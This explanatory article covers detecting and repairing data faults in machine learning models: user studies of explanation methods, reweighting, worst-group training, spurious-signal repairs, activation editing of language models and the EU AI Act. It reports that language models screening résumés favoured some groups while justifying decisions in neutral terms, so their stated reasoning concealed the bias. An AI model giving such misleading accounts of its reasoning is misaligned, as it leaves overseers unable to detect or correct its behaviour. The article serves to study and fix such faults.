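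With heat maps, the program was right 72% to 83% of the time on one collection of pictures and at least 98% of the time on the other. On the second collection, it did about as well with pictures that contained no planted signal and came from classes unrelated to the signal. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heat maps that would alert a person.

Their results are therefore compatible with the study of 200 people. The explanations contained the information, but in a form that people could not see. The program had also learned from dozens of networks with the same fault, so the signal was not really new to it. A developer with one suspect model has no such collection, and would have to guess at the fault to build one.

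### A grid of pictures as the comparison

Even when an explanation helps, a simpler method might help as much. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) compared two newer explanation methods with a plain grid of 50 pictures, sorted into five columns by the network's answer and how certain it was.

The pictures showed two kinds of imaginary animal made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. The researchers also linked the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks to its kind, but more weakly. The background and the animal's posture were unrelated to its kind.

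One of the newer methods generated counterfactuals, versions of a picture altered gradually until the network changes its answer. The other automatically found concepts in the network and highlighted them in example pictures. The researchers recruited 240 people with academic degrees and kept 192 after excluding those who had misunderstood the task or pasted the same answers repeatedly. Tutorial videos used examples with different biases to teach participants to look for features that a network relied on. Participants then judged whether each of five features was relevant to the network.

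| Feature | Grid of pictures | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| All features | 81% | 85% | 32% |

Neither method beat the grid overall. Counterfactuals made the colour bias easier to find, which is valuable because it was the hardest to see in the grid. But they also changed the background slightly, and some participants concluded that the background mattered. Participants who saw concepts did worse than guessing. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and every time, and couldn't tell whether a highlighted animal meant that its colour, shape or position mattered.

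Some people missed the colour bias because they expected a rule without exceptions. One wrote, "If the color was relevant peeky/stretchy would be in one color". Faults in real training data are rarely so consistent; most of the horse photographs, for example, had no watermark.

### Trust and perceived bias among non-experts

Other studies measure whether people think a model is biased and whether they trust it. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 818 people, most of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants judged a loan model that had learned from census data to favour men. One of the seven cases showed a man and a woman who differed only in sex but got different decisions. Nobody told the participants that the model was biased, but after each case they answered a question about whether the model used potentially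 discriminatory factors.

The study mainly compared six types of chart. Four explicitly showed the size and direction of each feature's effect, and the other two left readers to work these out. Average comprehension scores were 36 to 41 for the explicit charts and 23 to 24 for the others. Perceived bias was also higher with the explicit charts (12.6 to 15.0, compared with 10.5 to 11.9), and trust was lower (46 to 52, compared with 54 to 58). People who understood the model better generally trusted it less, mainly because they saw more bias in it.

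That is a sensible response to a biased model. But in further experiments, redesigning the chart to make the bias less noticeable also increased trust, even though the model was just as biased. The increase was a little under half as large as the one from making the model fairer.

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested what happens when an explanation is accurate but leaves out the fault. Their model predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8%.

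The researchers divided 83 people into three groups and gave them no warning. All of them saw eight candidates' profiles, the model's predictions and a note about who had built the model. One group also saw accuracy figures, and another saw those figures, charts of each candidate's scores, and profiles of similar candidates. None of the additions showed how race or sex affected the predictions.

People who saw everything agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the other two groups. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for those who saw the least. Twelve of the 28 people who saw the least mentioned a possible problem with race or sex, and fewer did in the other groups. Nobody fully worked out the rule.

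The loan charts listed sex as a factor and showed its effect, so clearer charts made the bias easier to see. The bar exam charts omitted the effect of race, so more detail only made the model look more thorough. A developer who tests an explanation by asking whether users find it satisfying could choose one that hides a fault.

### What non-experts can reveal about developers

Studies of non-experts are most informative about developers when the display itself hides the fault. If a blurred background leaves no recognisable mark on a heat map, expertise in machine learning won't help someone see it, and it won't help them see the effect of race on a chart that omits it.

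These studies are less informative about how well developers interpret what they can see. Developers are more likely to know that a spurious signal needn't appear in every case, which some of Sixt and colleagues' participants did not realise. Developers can also follow up a suspicion by removing a signal, checking the source of the data or training another model, whereas Colin and colleagues' participants had a fixed set of pictures and took five to eight minutes. But developers may be reluctant to reject a model they built themselves, a pressure crowd workers don't feel.

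There is little direct evidence about people with technical training. It comes mainly from the 27 graduate students, the 11 data scientists and part of Adebayo and colleagues' sample. That sample included 51 machine learning researchers and practitioners, but the median ratings combine their answers with everyone else's. Perceived bias and trust are also poor measures of whether someone can find a fault, because a developer may distrust a model without knowing which part of the data to check.

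### When explanations helped

Explanations worked best when the fault was visible. Snow, for example, fills much of a photograph, and a heat map can highlight it. Blur and small differences between foxes were much harder to identify.

People also did better when they already suspected a fault. The warned participants who rejected faulty dog classifiers had concept tests, which require naming a concept before testing it. The crowd workers who found missing values had practised on that exact fault. A warning isn't always necessary, since Colin and colleagues' participants learned the snow rule without one. But they saw many pictures in which the background and the animal suggested different answers, and a developer's sample may contain few or no such pictures.

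The third condition was knowledge of the field. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues used a program that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. It relied partly on email headers and authors' names, so it was right on 94% of test posts but only 57% of religious and atheist web pages. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning read its explanations and marked words that had nothing to do with religion. The researchers deleted those words and retrained the program, and its accuracy on the web pages improved over three rounds. The study had no group that marked words without explanations, so it doesn't show how much the explanations added. The workers could do the task because they knew what writing about religion looks like, whereas judging whether asthma should lower the risk of dying from pneumonia takes medical knowledge.

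No study varied all three conditions separately, so this pattern comes from comparing different experiments. It still suggests that, before looking at any explanations, developers can ask someone who knows the field to list possible faults, such as hospital tags, picture borders and filled-in values. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing heat maps for pictures that contain the suspected signal, and for the answer it may be tied to. For faults that nobody has thought of, developers can start with a grid of cases sorted by the model's answer and certainty, which takes little effort.

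## Repairing the data or the model, and checking the repair

A repair works only if it removes the fault that caused the errors. The table pairs each fault with a repair that fits it and one that doesn't.

| Fault | Repair that fits | Mismatched repair |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples of a group | Collect more examples from that group | Copying the existing examples, which the model may simply memorise |
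| Biased labels | Correct the labels or predict something else | Collecting more records from the same source, which repeats the bias |
| A spurious signal | Remove the signal, or add cases in which it no longer goes with the label | Collecting more cases from the same hospitals, which preserves the link |
| Old data | Retrain on recent cases or, for a language model, supply current documents | Balancing the groups in the old data, which gives a balanced picture of the past |

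A repair that doesn't match the fault can do harm. Ceccon and colleagues found signs that adding badly labelled records of a group can leave that group worse off than adding none. They advise developers to collect several candidate labels and work with people who know the field to choose among them.

When developers can't get new data or better labels, they can change how much the existing examples count, or change the model itself. With a transparent model, that may mean editing a single curve. Other models need the methods below.

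### Reweighting the examples

In 2011, Kamiran and Calders described a way to weight training examples so that group and label are no longer related. Each example gets the weight

(group's share of the data × label's share of the data) / (share of the data with both)

Suppose that 60 of 100 training examples come from group A and 36 of those are positive. The other 40 come from group B, and 12 of those are positive. Overall, 48% of the labels are positive.

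| Examples | Number | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 36 | 0.6 × 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.8 | 28.8 |
| Group A, negative | 24 | 0.6 × 0.52 / 0.24 = 1.3 | 31.2 |
| Group B, positive | 12 | 0.4 × 0.48 / 0.12 = 1.6 | 19.2 |
| Group B, negative | 28 | 0.4 × 0.52 / 0.28 = 0.74 | 20.8 |

The weighted positive rate is now 28.8/60 = 48% in group A and 19.2/40 = 48% in group B. The groups still count as 60 and 40 examples, so the method does not correct underrepresentation.

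Reweighting makes sense if the true rates are equal and biased labels created the difference. Even then, it restores only the overall rate. If prejudiced assessors rejected good candidates from group B, those candidates keep their negative labels. And if the assessors mostly rejected people with career breaks, the model can still learn to mark candidates down for career breaks.

Equalising the rates is wrong when the difference is real. Suppose a positive label means a patient has a disease that affects 60% of group A and 30% of group B. The weights multiply the odds of disease by 0.8/1.3, or 0.62, in group A and by 1.6/0.74, or 2.15, in group B. If the model can tell the groups apart, a patient with a true risk of 50% scores 38% in group A and 68% in group B. A doctor who treats everyone above 50% would miss sick people in group A and treat healthy people in group B. A developer therefore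 needs evidence from outside the labels, such as a second measure of health, before deciding that two groups should have the same rate.

### Training for the worst-off group

Worst-group training, or Group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss, rather than the average loss. In the first section's two-rule example, ordinary training selected a rule with a 40% error rate for the smaller group. Worst-group training would select the other rule, which errs on only 10% of that group but makes 13.5 more errors per thousand people overall.

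The program keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high. One common formula multiplies each weight by e^(step × loss) and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, a step of 1 changes their weights to 27% and 73%, though developers would use a much smaller step.

The same method can reduce a model's reliance on a spurious signal if each group is a combination of label and signal. If most dog images in the training data have a watermark and most cat images don't, the four groups are dogs and cats, each with and without the watermark. A model that relies on the watermark does worst on unmarked dogs and marked cats, so training concentrates on those two groups.

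This method can fail if a large network memorises the few examples in a rare group. The network's training loss is then near zero for every group, although it still fails on new cases. Developers counter this by penalising large parameters heavily and stopping training early.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is an alternative that takes less computation because it retrains only the last layer. A network's earlier layers turn a picture into a list of features, and the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. The method assumes that the earlier layers already detect what matters and that the last layer merely gives the spurious signal too much weight. The developer retrains the last layer on an equal number of examples from each group. The smallest group limits the size of this balanced set, so if there are four groups and the smallest has eight examples, the set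 has only 32.

### Five repairs for spurious signals

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared these two methods with three that use explanations:

- Projection (P-ClArC) finds the signal's direction in a network's internal numbers, as a concept test does, then moves every picture to the same point along that direction.
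- The penalty method (RR-ClArC) finds the same direction and retrains the network with an extra loss for being sensitive to it.
- Counterfactual training (CFKD) alters pictures until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the right answer has changed too. If the network switched to "smiling" only because a watermark became bolder, the altered picture joins the training data with the label "not smiling".

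The researchers used five image collections, each with one known spurious signal. They made two versions of four of these collections, with 1,000 pictures each. In one version, 98% of the pictures in each class fitted the signal, which left two rare groups. In the other, only one class was tied to the signal, which left one rare group. Each rare group had eight pictures for training and two for validation, the step in which developers choose between versions of a model. The fifth collection, of follicle images, kept its natural imbalance.

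Ordinary validation did not reveal the fault. In the version with two rare groups, the unrepaired tumour network was right on 99% of the validation pictures but on only 55.3% of test pictures drawn equally from all four groups. The table gives each network's test accuracy in percent, averaged over the groups, when the repairs used correct records of which pictures had the signal.

| Task and spurious signal | Rare groups | No repair | Last layer | Worst group | Projection | Penalty | Counterfactual |
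|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | Two | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Brightness of a square; background | One | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling; boldness of a watermark | Two | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Smiling; boldness of a watermark | One | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Blond hair; sex | Two | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
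| Blond hair; sex | One | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Tumour; hospital's colour cast | Two | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Tumour; hospital's colour cast | One | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Maturity of a follicle; its size | Natural | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
| Average | | 64.7 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 78.9 | 84.1 |

Counterfactual training did best in six of the nine tests. It did not improve results on the tumour pictures with one rare group. Delzer and Bender could not work out why, partly because judging an altered tissue picture takes medical expertise.

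The comparison gave counterfactual training an advantage, because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data and so supplied knowledge that the other repairs lacked. In practice, a human expert could supply that knowledge, but the researchers generated four altered pictures for each original, so the expert would have to judge about 4,000 pictures for a collection of 1,000. The comparison is also not an independent test, because both researchers helped write the paper that promotes the method, *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025).

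Last-layer retraining, by contrast, was tested at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend using pictures that the network has not seen, but the researchers reused training pictures to give every method the same data. In most tests, the network already classified all or nearly all of the 32 balanced pictures correctly, so it had little left to learn from them. The method raised accuracy by 10 points on the follicle collection, which supplied 93 pictures per group.

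### Repairs without group records

All of these repairs except counterfactual training require a record of which pictures contain the signal, and developers seldom have one. Delzer and Bender tried to reconstruct it with the method from the horse study, which groups similar heat maps. They obtained usable records in only five of the nine tests, and in neither of the tests with blond hair. In the smiling test with two rare groups, they assigned 30 pictures to one of those groups, but only six belonged there. With those records, the penalty method scored 57.0% instead of 68.7%. On the follicles it scored 68.8%, which was worse than no repair.

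Automatic grouping almost never worked, so even these results depended on the researchers picking out clusters by eye. They knew which signal they were looking for, which a developer may not.

Small validation sets also make it hard to tell which version of a network is best. A network that classifies a rare group at random has a 25% chance of getting both of the group's two validation pictures right. If a developer tries 20 unrelated versions of such a network, the chance that at least one gets both right is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. The developer may then choose that version even though it is no better than the others. Even with the follicles, which had more validation pictures in the rare groups, the projection chosen in validation scored 76.6% on the test, while a nearly identical version would have scored 81.1%. This is another reason to keep some of a small group's examples out of training.

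### Experts who guide the generation of data

If a group has too few records and nobody can collect more, a program can generate artificial ones that resemble the real ones. Such programs can produce records of impossible patients, such as someone both obese and underweight. They also tend to copy any bias in the original records.

Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues (2025), in *Explanatory Debiasing*, tested whether healthcare workers could guide the repair of a model's training data. The 35 participants, who included doctors, nurses and paramedics, used a tool for a model that predicted diabetes from 4,303 patient records with 93% accuracy. The tool showed how many patients were in each category, such as an age band, and how accurate the model was for them. Participants chose which categories needed more records, had a program generate them, corrected or deleted implausible ones, and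 retrained the model.

Accuracy rose for 24 participants, by 2.1% on average, and stayed the same for the other 11. An automated search that only tried to balance the categories reached 93.8% accuracy, slightly less than the participants' average. The participants who improved the model used more of their edits to correct diagnostic measurements such as blood sugar, but they did not make significantly more edits than the others. One participant reported fixing records that combined a very low body mass index with very high blood pressure.

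Expert edits can also introduce errors. After the repair, the records contained fewer outliers, and their features were more closely correlated. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that the experts restored real medical relationships. But experts who correct every unusual record could also erase accurate data about atypical patients, who may be the ones the model most needs to learn about.

The results got worse when participants requested more artificial records than there were real ones in the chosen category. Some generated over 50,000 records from the small dataset. Twenty real patients can't represent all the variety in their group, no matter how many artificial patients a program generates from them.

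The study is weak evidence that the repair made predictions fairer. The researchers measured overall accuracy and how evenly the records covered each category, and adding records to small categories improves coverage almost by definition. Everyone used the same explanations, so the results also can't show how much the explanations contributed.

### Editing a language model's internal numbers

The easiest repair for a biased language model is an instruction not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions on models that decided which applicants to interview. The instructions worked in simple tests, but gaps of up to 12% in interview rates appeared when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates.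 The gaps consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The models justified their decisions in neutral terms, so a developer who read their written reasoning would not have noticed the bias. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that two prompt-based repairs were ineffective.

Karvonen and Marks instead edited the numbers that a model computes while it reads a résumé. They first gave the model artificial texts about people of different races and averaged its internal numbers for each group. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling, gives a direction associated with race. As the model reads a new résumé, a program moves its internal numbers to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

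new numbers = old numbers + (midpoint − current position) × direction

If the two groups' average positions are 1 and 3, every résumé gets position 2. The program does this at each layer and repeats the process separately for gender.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1% in most cases and less than 2.5% in all of them. It also worked when the résumés had no names but mentioned a college, such as Morehouse, where most students are Black. Deleting names leaves such clues in place. On a general knowledge test, two of the models' scores fell by less than half a percent, and a third model's fell by between 1% and 3.7%. That test doesn't measure whether a model still recognises the better candidate. The edit requires access to the model's internal numbers.

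A fixed correction to the scores would be less reliable because the bias can change direction. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports that inclusive language in a job advertisement led models to favour non-white candidates, while coded language about cultural fit led models to penalise them. Adding the same number of points to one group's scores would therefore reduce the gap for some advertisements and widen it for others.

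The choice of repair also depends on which stage of training caused the bias. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten pairs of models before and after later training on sample answers and ratings. Later training increased the advantage of female and Black candidates roughly fivefold and more than doubled the penalty for disabled ones. This may be partly because no detail of an application had much effect beforehand, since later training also made qualifications count three to five times as much. But the advantages for women and Black candidates grew more than that, so developers who want to reduce them should examine the later training data before changing the original training text.

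### Checking the repair

The developer compares the original and repaired models on the same cases, none of which were used to train or repair either model. These should include cases newer than the training data, because a repair may work only for the period its data came from. Generated records should be used only for training and kept out of the test.

If faulty labels caused the problem, the test data need better labels too. Testing on a few hundred cases that experts have relabelled may reveal more than testing on thousands with the old labels.

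A lower score on the old test set can mean that the repair worked. Suppose a spurious signal matches the label in 98% of the old test cases. A model that uses only this signal scores 98%, while a repaired model that is right 90% of the time in every group scores 90%. If the signal is absent when the models are deployed, the repaired model still scores 90%, while the original does no better than chance.

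Averages can hide harm to one group. In the blond hair test with two rare groups, last-layer retraining raised the average accuracy from 72.7% to 73.1% but lowered the worst group's from 38.2% to 35.8%. Developers should report every group's results, including those of groups that the repair did not target. Wang and colleagues found that, across the models that had undergone later training, disabled candidates were selected 6% less often than otherwise identical ones. An edit for race and gender doesn't address that gap. Developers also need to check other outputs, because a repair that equalised hiring ratings could leave a pay gap unchanged. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* reports that most models rated women as more qualified and more hirable but recommended lower pay for them.

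Removing one spurious signal may lead a model to rely on another. When Delzer and Bender grouped heat maps of tissue pictures, one cluster contained pictures with a black bar, which appeared only in the healthy class. In the blond hair pictures, the clusters often reflected background colour instead of sex. The researchers had not planned for either signal. A network that can no longer use the hospital's colours might start using the black bar, so the developer has to repeat the search for faults on the repaired model.

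### When a system's output becomes training data

A repaired model can bring the fault back through its own decisions. Suppose a lender's model gives one type of applicant a 40% chance of repaying when the true figure is 70%, and the lender approves only people above 50%. Nobody of that type gets a loan, so the lender gets no repayment records that would reveal the low estimate. If the model instead gave a 70% estimate to people whose true chance was 40%, the lender would approve them and soon see the defaults. Wrongful rejections are therefore harder to detect from the lender's data than wrongful approvals, and tend to persist.

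To break this cycle, the lender can approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. If it made 100 such loans, about 70 would be repaid, giving an estimated repayment rate of about 70% for this group, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The lender would have to absorb the losses from about 30 defaults.

Policing has a similar problem. Two districts may have equal crime even though past patrols recorded 60% of offences in one and 40% in the other. If the police follow a model that divides patrols in the same proportions, and record offences wherever they patrol, each year's records will again show 60% and 40% and match the model, although both are wrong.

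Text written by language models can distort the training data of later models. Developers often set a model to favour its most probable words, which makes common statements even more common. Suppose 90% of texts give one answer to a question and 10% give another, and a model's setting squares the odds. The odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, and the rarer answer's share falls to 1.2%. A second model trained only on that output, with the same setting, would give the rarer answer about 0.015% of the time. If half of the second model's training data were original text, the rarer answer would still make up 5.6% of the data.

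Model-written text can also make old facts look new. If a model with a 2024 cutoff writes a web page in 2026, the page has a recent date but may contain outdated facts. A developer who refreshes the training data by selecting recent pages would include that page. Similarly, when a program helps produce labels, the next model learns the program's errors as correct answers. Developers can limit these effects by recording whether a person or a program made each text, label and decision, and by keeping a test set that no model has helped to label.

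### The record to leave

Developers who reuse a dataset need to know what it contains and what others have already repaired. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2021) proposed a widely used format, the datasheet. It records the answers to standard questions about why the dataset was created, whom it covers, how it was collected and labelled, what was changed, which uses it suits, and who maintains it.

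The most useful entries in the record are specific. "The test data contain 23 deaths among Hispanic patients" is more helpful than "Some groups are underrepresented". For labels, the record should include both the recorded quantity and the one it stands for, such as cost of care and need for care. It should also include how the data represent missing readings and the dates of the oldest and newest cases. Finally, it should list known gaps, failed repairs, and each group's results before and after every repair.

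Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires parts of this work for high-risk systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Their training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also suit the place and setting in which people will use the system.

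The article requires the companies that provide such systems to examine where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, and what they are supposed to measure. Providers must look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights or lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. They must take suitable measures against those biases and identify gaps in the data. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive information such as race or health to detect and correct bias when other data would not be enough. A separate article requires technical documentation, including datasheets on the training data where relevant.

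The Act doesn't specify which measures of bias to use or how large a gap is acceptable. Ceccon and colleagues say this leaves developers unsure how much checking is enough.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties from August 2, 2026 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2027 to systems in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. Providers can check the current consolidated text of the Act to see which dates apply.
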